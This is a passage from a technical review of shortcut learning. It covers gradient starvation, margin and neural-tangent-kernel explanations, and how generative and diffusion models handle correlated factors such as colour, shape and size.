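| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% |

In a diagonal training set there are no exceptions, so the margin keeps growing and the push on the core factor approaches zero.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of the first step for very wide networks. If the majority's share is α, the network relies on the shortcut factor at first when that factor's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core factor. The shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core factor with a 90% majority, and more than 5 times as strong with a 60% majority. When this condition holds, the expected loss for some time after the start of training is below 0.69 on majority examples and above 0.69 on minority examples, so the network gets worse on the minority before it can improve.

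This explains why networks learn the core factor late, but not why they often never learn it. The minority examples continue to contribute to the gradient for as long as the network misclassifies them.

### Gradient starvation

One proposed answer is *gradient starvation*, in which a factor learned early uses up the signal the network needs to learn the others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed in a simplified network that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in the same class.

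In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not change this.

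Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

d(response to j) / d(strength of i)² < 0

They prove that this happens in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, if two features of unequal strength affect some of the same examples. The proof's "features" are patterns in the network's gradients, which need not match factors such as colour or shape. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

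The proof suggests a remedy: penalise large scores instead of large weights by adding (λ/2) f(x)² to the loss. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The improvement is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems, because colour is the more accurate predictor of the training labels. The penalised network's training accuracy was only 70.0%, below the 85% that colour alone would give, so the penalty did more than restore a neglected factor. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the penalty on the test environment, and warn readers to interpret the result with that in mind.

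In a follow-up test on blank images with only the reversed colour, ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. But only the ordinary network gave its answers with complete confidence. When the digit was also visible, it could outweigh colour in the penalised network. Learning the shortcut factor may therefore do less harm than continuing to raise the score based on it.

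### The margin argument

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem remains even if training continues indefinitely. Each example in the paper has 300 numbers. One is the core factor, which always equals the label, −1 or +1. Another is the shortcut factor, which is −10 or +10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 are random noise.

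A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of around 10⁻⁹, although it had fewer parameters than examples. Its accuracy fell below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut factor agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority ones. The model had fitted the minority examples in the training set, so the signal from them was strong enough to learn from, but the model used that signal to memorise them by their noise.

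Puli and colleagues explain this with a known result about gradient descent. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. If a linear model can separate the classes, the direction of its weights approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

This criterion favours the shortcut factor because its values are larger and so need a smaller weight. With 10,000 examples, 10 of them exceptions, and 3,000 noise numbers per example, using the core factor alone requires a weight of 1, which contributes 1 to the sum of squared weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut factor contributes only 0.01 and gives the majority the same margin, but it leaves the exceptions at −1. Each exception has its own pattern of noise, so small weights on the 3,000 noise numbers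 can raise its margin by 2. This adds about 4/3,000 to the sum for each exception, or 0.013 for all 10. These weights slightly disturb the other margins, but even after correcting for that, the total is below 0.1, compared with 1 for the core factor.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut factor than on the core factor if exceptions are rare, the shortcut factor is large enough, and there are many more noise numbers than exceptions. This result requires the noise. They point out that Ahuja and colleagues left it out of an earlier analysis of a similar task and concluded that the model learns only the core factor. The model does not need the noise when there are no exceptions. The max-margin classifier for a diagonal training set with these two factors would get about 99% of its score from the shortcut factor, because each factor's contribution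 is proportional to the square of its size.

In gradient starvation, one feature reduces the signal for learning another, whereas in the margin argument, the solution that training approaches itself favours the shortcut factor, however long training lasts. Both factors in Puli and colleagues' data are linear, so a preference for linear functions over more complex ones cannot explain the result.

But the remedies overlap. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model must use only the core factor in this task if it gives every training example the same margin and there are more examples than numbers in each input. One of the losses they propose to even out the margins is the penalty on large scores from *Gradient Starvation*. The penalty works on their data even though the data violate an assumption of the starvation proof, which favours the margin account in this case. On most other data,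 its success would fit either account.

They also found signs of the same effect in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, which is correlated with gender. Changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights altered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The best network came from the 13th epoch of a run with high values of both, when the majority and minority groups still had similar losses of about 0.4. The researchers attribute this to limited margins, but stopping so early also gives the network less time to memorise exceptions.

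### The neural tangent kernel

Another group of theories asks which patterns a network can learn fastest. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes the network's output on another. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

the dot product of the two gradients with respect to the parameters. Two images with a large kernel value are learned together. As a network becomes extremely wide, its kernel barely changes during training, which makes it possible to calculate the whole course of training in advance.

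For n training examples, the kernel is an n × n table of numbers. It can be broken down into eigenvectors, which are patterns of outputs across the examples, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With the squared error as the loss, the remaining error in pattern i after time t is

error at time t = e^(−ηλᵢt) × initial error,

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the error in the slower pattern remains when the error in the faster one has fallen to 1%.

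Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain why availability matters in their two-factor generator. They consider very wide networks with one hidden layer and assume that each class is tightly clustered. With linear units, the kernel has only one pattern that the network can learn, and changing a factor's availability changes the size of that pattern's contribution but not the pattern's shape. With ReLU units, and a quadratic approximation to the kernel, there are two patterns. Changing availability then alters their relative contributions, and therefore the shape of the function the network learns.

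They then compare how sensitive this function is to the availability of each factor. For linear networks, the sensitivities are always equal. For ReLU networks, the difference has the same sign as

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²,

so the network is more sensitive to the factor with the larger product of amplification α and class separation μ. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut factor and 0.9 for the core factor, the shortcut factor prevails if it is amplified more than 1.24 times as much.

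The theorem gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative. The quantity in the theorem also differs from shortcut bias. The linear network's single pattern gives each hidden number a weight of α²μ, so it depends heavily on the amplified factor, yet linear networks had little shortcut bias in the experiments. Their convergence to the optimal classifier after enough training explains this more easily than the theorem does.

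Lim and colleagues connect the eigenvalues to the number of examples that share a shortcut. For a linear network and clusters whose means are at right angles, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

λ_k = v + π_k m_k²,

where v is the average variance within clusters, π_k the cluster's share of the data and m_k the distance of its mean from the origin. In the example with clusters of 45% and 5%, a distance of 3 and a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 5.05 and 1.45. When the error for a large cluster has fallen to 1%, about 27% of the error for a small one remains. The majority's patterns are therefore the first that the network learns, as well as those with the most weight after training.

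Lim and colleagues therefore dispute that the pursuit of large margins is the only major cause. They prove that with a very strong penalty on scores, a linear network trained on cross-entropy learns the same decision boundary as one trained on the squared error, and that this boundary still favours the large clusters. The result is compatible with Puli and colleagues' theorem about equal margins. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core factor equals the label exactly, so a model can give all examples the same margin by using that factor alone. When examples scatter around the cluster means, no linear model can make all the margins equal, and the compromise favours the majority.

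Lim and colleagues also applied their kernel-based availability score to pretrained ResNet-18s. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut label scored higher than the true one. However, they had identified the shortcut label by inspecting the networks' predictions, so the result confirms that the networks learned an easy pattern but doesn't show that the kernel could have predicted which one.

### A shortcut competing with XOR

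The kernel theories assume that a network's internal features hardly change, whereas real networks learn new features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer ReLU network as it learns its features from scratch. Each input consists of d numbers, each −1 or +1. The core factor is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two: the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label alone, nor does any weighted sum of the two. The third number is the shortcut factor, which equals the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

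The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a batch of examples. Here, every batch consists of newly generated examples, so the network cannot reduce its loss by memorising old ones. The proof divides training into phases:

- In phase Ia, which is very short, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut factor comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
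- In phase Ib, the weight on the shortcut factor grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the shortcut factor almost entirely.
- Phase II takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so the shortcut factor grows more slowly. The same margins reduce the growth of the XOR weights exponentially.

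At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases. By then the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut factor, so the shortcut has prevented it from learning XOR.

The theorem requires the minority share to be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Only phase II needs this condition. If the share stays constant, the weight on the shortcut factor eventually grows until the minority influences training as much as the majority. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and batches of 5,000. When the minority share was large enough, the weight on the shortcut factor rose and then fell, and around the 500th update several units began to learn XOR. The network eventually classified both groups correctly.

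However, the network retained the shortcut factor. Some units ended up with large weights for XOR, others with large weights for the shortcut factor, and few with both. The larger the minority share, the more units learned XOR.

For a simplified model with a single unit, they also calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut factor. Its weight grows exponentially at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

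The logarithm is the margin at which the shortcut stops growing, and 2λ(1 − λ) is the weakened push on the core factor, averaged over all examples. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the core factor takes about 5 times as long to overtake the shortcut with a minority share of 1% as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1% as with 10%. If the simplified model is right, a constant minority share delays the network's learning of the core factor but doesn't prevent it. Testing this for whole networks would require much longer training runs at small minority shares.

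Training on fresh examples may explain much of the difference from Puli and colleagues' results. Their linear model could memorise the 100 minority examples, which would then stop influencing training. The XOR network keeps receiving new minority examples, and it can classify them correctly only by using the core factor.

### Does mini-batch noise favour the core factor?

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set for every update. Mini-batches make the updates noisier, because each batch differs a little from the whole. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this noise determines which factor training favours, with full-batch descent favouring the shortcut factor and mini-batches favouring the core factor.

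They assume that the network already contains one subnetwork for each factor. They treat each training example as a player with two possible strategies, since its gradient can mainly train either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork. The payoff is how much an update lowers that example's loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random. As the probability of a random switch approaches zero, all examples end up following the shortcut strategy under full-batch gradient descent, but the core strategy when training uses mini-batches and enough examples.

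Batch size matters because it determines how strongly the majority outweighs a rare strategy. In Li and colleagues' formula, the payoff for the only core-strategy example in a batch of B is proportional to

1/B − γ(B − 1)/B,

where γ measures how much an update for one subnetwork harms examples that train the other. If γ is 0.2, the payoff is about −0.2 in a full batch of 1,000 examples but +0.1 in a batch of 4. In a batch of 128, the size they used in their experiment, it is −0.19, hardly better than in the full batch. At least 22 of the 128 examples would have to follow the core strategy before its payoff became positive. Random switches could eventually bring this about, but the theorem is about unlimited time and does not say how long it takes. It also assumes that the core strategy has more loss left to remove than the shortcut strategy.

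Li and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Networks trained with full batches and with batches of 128 both classified every training image correctly. Their accuracy on new images was 97.10% and 98.06% respectively, but these images came from the same source as the training data, so the difference does not show which factor the networks used. Two other results are more relevant. In a two-dimensional projection of each image's gradient, the images separated by colour under full-batch training and by digit class under mini-batch training. The researchers also report that a direct measure of shortcut bias, based on pairs of images for which colour and digit conflict, fell as batches became smaller. Adding random noise to the images raised this bias, as expected from the margin argument if networks use the noise to memorise exceptions.

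At first sight, LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem contradicts this, because their network trains on mini-batches and still learns the shortcut. But the proof requires batches so large that the differences between them hardly matter, which makes the training resemble full-batch descent on unlimited data. The other assumptions differ too:

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
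| Examples | new in every batch | a fixed training set |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Subnetworks | have to form during training | exist from the start |
| Minority share | approaches zero in the theorem | not specified in the theorems |
| Length of training | limited | unlimited |

The theorems are therefore compatible. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, networks learned XOR with batches of 5,000, which is harder to reconcile with the broader claim that learning the core factor depends on noisy updates. Noise may still help when the training set is fixed and the network can memorise the exceptions.

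The XOR data would allow a direct test. An experimenter could keep the minority share at 10% and train identical networks with different batch sizes, once on a fixed training set and once on new examples. All the networks would need the same learning rate and number of updates, because one pass through a fixed training set contains many updates with small batches but only one with a full batch. The experimenter would then compare the networks' accuracy on new minority examples throughout training. If noise itself favours the core factor, smaller batches should raise this accuracy in both conditions, and adding artificial noise of the same size and structure to full-batch updates should have a similar effect. If memorisation is what matters, networks should do much better when trained on new examples than on the fixed set, whatever the batch size. Repeating the test with both losses, and with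 networks that already contain both subnetworks, would show whether Li and colleagues' result depends on those assumptions.

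## Sampling from a generative model trained on correlated factors

Off-diagonal combinations, such as a small blue triangle, never appear in a diagonal training set. The data therefore do not determine how a classifier should label them, but a generative model that has learned the training distribution perfectly never draws them. If a share ε of a model's images are off-diagonal, the model needs at least −log₂(1 − ε) extra bits on average to encode a training image, or 0.15 bits if ε is 10%. The denoising loss of a diffusion model is also lowest for the true training distribution. Keeping the correlation therefore lowers a generative model's training loss, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

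For a generator, a "shortcut" means failing to produce valid combinations of factors that a user or a later task needs, since reproducing the correlation in the training data is not itself a mistake. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) gives the example of Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder. Most recordings of it come from people in their 30s and 40s, but children can have it too. A generator meant to enlarge a medical dataset should be able to produce a recording from a child with the syndrome, even if the training set has none.

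In other data, the missing combinations are impossible. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* on drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow, with the sun and the shadow always on opposite sides of the pole. A drawing with both on the same side would be a new combination, like a small blue triangle, but it would be physically wrong. Nothing in the training images distinguishes impossible combinations from those that are merely missing, so whether new combinations are desirable depends on what the generator is for.

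### Counting new combinations with an oracle

To test a generator, the experimenter trains it on the diagonal set, draws many samples, labels every factor in each sample with an oracle classifier, and counts the off-diagonal samples. Repeating this for versions of the model saved during training shows how the count changes. The experimenter has to train the oracle on all combinations, because an oracle trained only on the diagonal could infer the shape from the colour and miss every mismatch.

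The count of off-diagonal images is hard to interpret without a chance level. With K factors of L values each, a model that combined the factors independently would produce off-diagonal images at a rate of 1 − L^(1−K). With three values per factor, that is 67% for two factors and 96% for four. An oracle that labelled meaningless blobs at random would give the same rates, so a very high count may only mean that the model fails to generate recognizable images.

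A good oracle makes errors too. If it labels each factor correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right in 96% of images. About 4% of flawless diagonal samples would then count as new. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a formula for such errors with two-valued labels, which in this case is

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b),

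where p is the true share of off-diagonal images, a is the probability that the oracle recognises an off-diagonal image, and b is the same for a diagonal image. If a and b are both 96%, a true share of 50% comes out as 50%, but a true share of 1% comes out as 4.9%. Oracle errors therefore matter most when new combinations are rare, as they are late in training.

Solving the formula for p corrects the estimate. Teo and colleagues tested their correction on hand-labelled faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator. With a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimated share of one gender was off by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction reduced this error to 0.62%. But the correction requires the oracle's accuracy on generated images, and experimenters usually measure accuracy on real ones. In *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?*, the oracles' accuracy fell by about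 5% on generated images. It probably falls further on the poor images a generator produces early in training.

### Three stages on coloured dSprites

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, ran this test on coloured dSprites, with colour, size, shape and orientation perfectly correlated. They trained a diffusion model with about 9 million parameters on 34,998 diagonal images for up to 1,200 epochs, and sorted its samples with an oracle they describe as near-perfect. They did not filter out bad samples. They distinguish three stages:

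- In the *burn-in* stage, a large share of the samples are off-diagonal, but the images do not yet resemble the data.
- In the *originative* stage, fewer samples are off-diagonal, but the images are recognisable. They include hearts in colours that hearts never had in training.
- In the *exact* stage, the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and the new combinations all but disappear.

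The originative stage lasted from about epoch 10 to epoch 100. It came much later on two face photograph datasets, at about epochs 450 to 800 for UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. The researchers had no oracle count for the faces, so they identified the stage by how well the samples worked in the remedy they were developing, which trains classifiers to disagree on those samples.

Epoch counts are misleading because the face sets were so small, with 1,634 and 2,914 training images. Measured in images processed, the stage ran from 0.35 to 3.5 million for dSprites, from 0.7 to 1.3 million for UTKFace and from 2.9 to 3.5 million for CelebA. These ranges are much closer together than the ranges in epochs, so the timing may depend more on the amount of training than on the kind of image.

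### Separated factors or unfinished drawings?

A green heart from the originative stage could mean that the model represents colour and shape separately and has not yet learned that they are correlated. It could also mean that the model still generates images poorly. That is the obvious explanation in the burn-in stage, and the same problem may persist to a lesser degree in the originative stage.

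With four factors, a small error in any one of them is enough to make a sample off-diagonal. The oracle must assign every shape a class, so it may label a lopsided ellipse as a heart. The orientation classes are intervals, so a shape that is a few degrees off can fall in the wrong one. If most of the new combinations differ from the diagonal only in orientation, they are weak evidence that the model separates factors. Showing this would require a count for each factor instead of a single total.

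Diffusion models also produce images that lie between training examples. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It occasionally generated numbers in the gaps, though less often with more training data. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the wider gap between 2 and 4. They attribute the in-between numbers to the network learning a smooth transition between clusters where the correct denoising rule switches abruptly.

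A medium-sized purple shape is halfway between a small red one and a large blue one. An oracle with only three colour labels might label it "red, medium", which would count as a new combination. A heart in exactly the colour of the training squares would be better evidence of one.

Another of Aithal and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain as blending. Their training pictures had three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, so shape and position were perfectly correlated. A small fraction of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, so at least one copy was in a column where that shape never appeared in training.

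New combinations can also arise because a network processes only part of the image at a time. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) points out that a perfect denoiser for a finite training set would only return copies of the training images, so anything new comes from the network's limitations. In its experiments with 1,000 face photographs, networks copied the photographs when each output pixel depended on a large area of the input, and produced distorted faces when the area was too small. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) compares samples from diffusion models with those from purely local models, and finds that they agree most closely early in training, after 10 to 30 epochs. A network that works on small patches can give a shape a consistent colour without representing the size of the whole shape.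 It would then pair colours with new sizes without representing either one separately.

A simple control would measure how much bad drawing contributes to the off-diagonal labels. The experimenter would train three more models, each on only one of the diagonal combinations, until their samples were as recognisable as the original model's. A model trained only on small red squares has nothing to recombine, so any off-diagonal labels must come from errors in drawing or labelling. If the original model produces more of them, the excess comes from recombining or blending. Measuring the exact colours and sizes would help to distinguish recombining from blending.

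Before diffusion models became common, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) ran experiments much like this control on two older kinds of generator in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and makes new images from random codes. When every training image contained exactly six dots, the generated images contained between four and nine. When the training images had two very different values of a factor, the distribution of generated values was close to the sum of the distributions that each value gave on its own. Similar values merged. After training on discs that were 30% or 40% red, the models most often generated discs that were 35% red,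 which were absent from the training data.

However, a model can draw imprecisely without breaking the link between categories. Han and colleagues measured their samples using colour and geometry instead of an oracle, and excluded any picture with a missing element, which removed between 25% and 42% of the samples in each of their four tasks. Of the roughly 5,250 that remained, only one broke a coarse rule, such as keeping the sun and the shadow on opposite sides. But the models did not reliably follow exact rules, such as placing the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow on a straight line. This imprecision produced new pairings of sun height and shadow length, which an experimenter who divided height and length into intervals could have mistaken for recombination.

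### Pairwise statistics before higher-order ones

We would expect stages like these if diffusion models learned some properties of their data before others. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) distinguishes between pairwise and higher-order statistics. Pairwise statistics are the covariances, which describe how strongly any two pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve more than two pixels, and sharp edges and outlines depend on them.

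To find out which of these a model uses, Bardone and colleagues drew two random copies of greyscale CIFAR-10 from Gaussian distributions, one with the same average image as CIFAR-10 and one with the same average and the same covariances. They then trained a diffusion model on the real images and measured how well it removed noise from the real images and from the copies. If the model does equally well on the real images and a copy, it is not yet using anything that the copy lacks. For about the first 1,000 updates, or about 100,000 images at 100 per update, the loss was the same on the real images as on the copy with matching covariances. After that, it was lower on the real images. The researchers found the same order on CelebA.

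They also proved a version of this for a denoiser with a single hidden unit. Its inputs are lists of d numbers that look like plain noise except along two directions, u and v:

x = √β_u λ u + √β_v ν v + noise

Here β_u and β_v set the strength of the two signals. The variable λ is Gaussian and makes the data vary more along u than in other directions, so u can be detected from the covariances. The variable ν is either +1 or −1, but the noise along v is reduced to keep the variance there the same as in any ordinary direction, and v can be detected only from fourth-order statistics.

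The unit's weights start out at random, with an overlap of only about 1/√d with either direction. Early in training, the push towards a direction is proportional to

overlap^(k−1),

where k is the lowest order of statistics that reveals it. With 100 numbers per input, the overlap is about 0.1, so this term is 0.1 for u and 0.001 for v. Bardone and colleagues prove that the denoiser finds u after a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but needs at least on the order of d³ to find v. For 100 numbers, and ignoring constants, that is the difference between a hundred examples and a million.

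If λ and ν are positively correlated, however, the denoiser can find v with almost as few examples as it needs for u, provided that its initial weights have components of the same sign along both. This case is more relevant to a diagonal training set, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a generator trained on such data to learn an easy factor long before a hard one.

Pairwise statistics here describe pairs of pixels, not pairs of factors. If red shapes are always small and blue shapes are always large, two pixels that are far apart can both be blue but not both red, so the pixel covariances already contain part of the correlation between colour and size. A model that learns pairwise statistics first therefore does not necessarily learn each factor before it learns their correlation.

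Comparing losses could still determine what happens in the originative stage. The experimenter would replace the Gaussian copy with dSprites images that include all factor combinations in equal numbers. These images have the same colours, shapes and sizes as the training set, in the same proportions, but without the correlation. If the model already produced recognisable images but removed noise equally well from diagonal and off-diagonal ones, it would have learned the factors but not their correlation. The comparison would be most informative with enough noise to hide the outline but not the colour, because the model would then have to guess the shape and could use the colour to do so. This test requires no oracle, and badly drawn samples could not distort it.

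### When a factor appears in only one class

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* compares all three kinds of generator. In one experiment, every handwritten 1 in the training set was green and every other digit was red. Green was therefore both rare and perfectly correlated with one class. The comparison models were identical but trained on balanced data, in which half the examples of every digit were green. Each model generated 1,000 images, and one oracle identified the digit in each image while another identified its color.

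The GAN trained on the skewed data made 87% of its 1s green and about 1% of its other digits green. The GAN trained on balanced data made 35% of its 1s green. It should have made 50% green, so without this comparison it would be easy to misjudge the effect of the skew. The researchers repeated the test with the digit 2 and with four changes to the pen strokes, such as thickening or fractures. The diffusion models reproduced the correlation between the factor and its digit in every case. GANs also tended strongly to do so, and VAEs less strongly.

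The diffusion models also produced the best-looking images, which fits the pattern on coloured dSprites, where models that fit the data more closely produced fewer new combinations. The VAEs may therefore produce more new combinations partly because they fit the data less well. The study's significance test appears too lenient. It treats the result for each digit as if it came from all 1,000 images, when only about 100 show that digit, which makes the test statistic about three times too large. A difference as large as 87% against 35% would still be significant after correcting this, but some of the smaller ones may not be.

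If a class is merely rare, the model may also learn it at a different time from the others. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified diffusion model trained on Gaussian clusters, one per class. The model first learns and then memorises the classes with the most internal variation. Making a class rarer causes the model to learn it later but memorise individual examples sooner, which shortens the useful period in between.

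The theory was tested by training diffusion models on sneakers and one other Fashion MNIST class at a time. Sneakers vary the least of the ten classes. The more the other class varied, the larger the gap tended to be between the times at which the model memorised the two classes. Memorising single images differs from preserving correlations between factors, but the result points to a risk in early stopping, because an epoch within the originative stage for one class may come too early or too late for another.

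### Changes in how often an attribute appears

Other researchers ask whether a generator changes the frequency of single attributes, for example by producing a higher proportion of smiling faces than the training set contains. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. They labeled 10,000 generated images and the real validation images with the same classifier, so that its errors would partly cancel out in the comparison.

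The changes were small. For the large diffusion model on CelebA, clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points, and attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "big nose", by at least 3.25. On DeepFashion, the figures were 0.98 and 4.73. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the classifier. Many faces lie close to its boundary between young and not young, so a slight change in the generated faces changes the label it gives to many of them. BigGAN, a large GAN, shifted the attributes more than the large diffusion model did, although the two models' images scored about equally well on a standard measure of quality.

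These frequencies do not measure whether a generator keeps factors correlated. With three colours, a third of the images are red in both the diagonal training set and the full grid. A generator could therefore break every correlation without changing the frequency of any colour, shape or size.

Zhao and colleagues trained generative models on rendered scenes with two objects, in which one shape pair appeared in only a quarter of the possible colour pairs. With 16 combinations of shapes and colours in all, the models rarely produced the restricted shape pair in new colours, but with 81 they produced it in all colours almost equally often. In both cases, the restricted pair appeared about as often as in the training set.

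The number of training combinations had the same effect in their other experiments. They varied a coloured disc's size, position and proportion of red, which gives about 2,000 combinations, and trained GANs and VAEs on 10 to 400 of them, chosen at random. Models trained on 10 or 20 combinations reproduced them almost exactly, while models trained on about 100 also produced many new ones. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of images made no difference.

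A diagonal training set with three combinations is at the low end of this range, so these results would lead us to expect no new combinations in the exact stage. But the random selection changed both the number of combinations and the correlation between factors. Among 100 randomly chosen discs, each of the five sizes occurs in about 20 combinations, with many different positions and amounts of red, so the factors are only weakly correlated. In a diagonal training set with 100 values per factor, each value would still occur with only one value of every other factor. Comparing these two training sets would show whether generators need many combinations or need training data that pairs each value with several others.

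## Asking a generative model for combinations it has not seen

An unconditional model trained on a diagonal set can produce a small blue triangle only by departing from its training distribution. A conditional model takes factor values as an extra input, so an experimenter can request a small blue triangle directly. If the training set contains none, the training loss never measures the model's response to this request, and the result depends on how the network generalizes from the requests it was trained on.

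At each training step, a conditional diffusion model receives a noisy image with values for factors such as colour and shape, and learns to predict the noise. Researchers often blank out some of the values at random, so the model also learns to predict the noise from the image with only the colour, only the shape or neither. They can then request a blue triangle in two ways. Direct sampling gives the model both values at once. Composed sampling runs the model separately with only "blue", with only "triangle" and with no values, then combines the three predictions.

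If a training set is fully diagonal, so that colour 1 always comes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2, and so on, a generative model cannot learn from it which input controls colour and which controls shape. The two inputs always carry the same number, so the network can ignore one of them, and swapping them would not change any training example. Experiments that request unseen combinations therefore use training sets that at least partly break the correlation.

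### Concept graphs

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, arranged the eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes as the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph. Each edge joins two combinations that differ in one factor. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 images from four corners: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Three of the missing combinations (small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles) are one step from the nearest training combination, and the fourth, small blue triangles, is two steps away.

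After every epoch, the researchers generated 50 images per request and used three linear probes to estimate the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right. The score is the product of these probabilities. They trained the probes on the diffusion model's own training images, which included no blue triangles, but red and blue are probably different enough that this doesn't matter for the colour probe.

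The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but most of its images were red until about the 10th. It learned to draw the blue combinations one step away around the 20th epoch, and small blue triangles around the 40th. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth factor, the model again learned nearer combinations before more distant ones. The result was similar on CelebA with gender, smiling and hair colour as the factors, except that the model learned one missing combination before those it was trained on.

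The score for small blue triangles stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a combination requires n separate abilities, and the network has a probability p of acquiring each one at any step. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If p is 5%, the network has a 90% chance of having a single ability after 45 steps, all three abilities after 66 and all ten after 89. The more abilities a combination needs, the longer its score stays near zero and the more steeply it then rises. An average of the three probabilities would have risen smoothly, because a small red triangle would earn partial credit when the request was for a small blue one.

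The experiment only partly fits this model. The delay came almost entirely from colour, although all three factors were equally skewed in training, with three common combinations for every rare one. The formula also assumes that an ability, once acquired, works everywhere. The generative model should then have been able to make small triangles blue as soon as it could make large triangles and small circles blue, but it needed about 20 more epochs. Its control of colour seems to have depended on the object's shape and size.

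The model failed when Okawa and colleagues trained it on a different set of four corners. They kept the large red circles, large red triangles and large blue circles, but replaced the small red circles with small blue triangles. All the small shapes were now triangles, and the model drew small triangles when prompted for small circles. This is shortcut learning in a generator, because the network used the value for size as information about shape. Fine-tuning on either small red circles or small blue circles did not fix the problem, and the model lost the ability to draw combinations it had already learned.

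The number of examples matters too. The model started to control colour with about 10 large blue circles, but it controlled shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. It needed more of these examples to generate the missing combinations than to generate the training combinations.

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) reports another success with the first arrangement. Its images show circles that vary in size, colour and background. The training set had 50,000 images each of a base combination and the three combinations that differ from it in one factor. The model generated all four missing combinations correctly.

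### Conditional independence and CoInD

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, ask what a model must learn for composed sampling to work. Their condition is that, given an image, its colour and digit are independent:

p(colour, digit | image) = p(colour | image) × p(digit | image)

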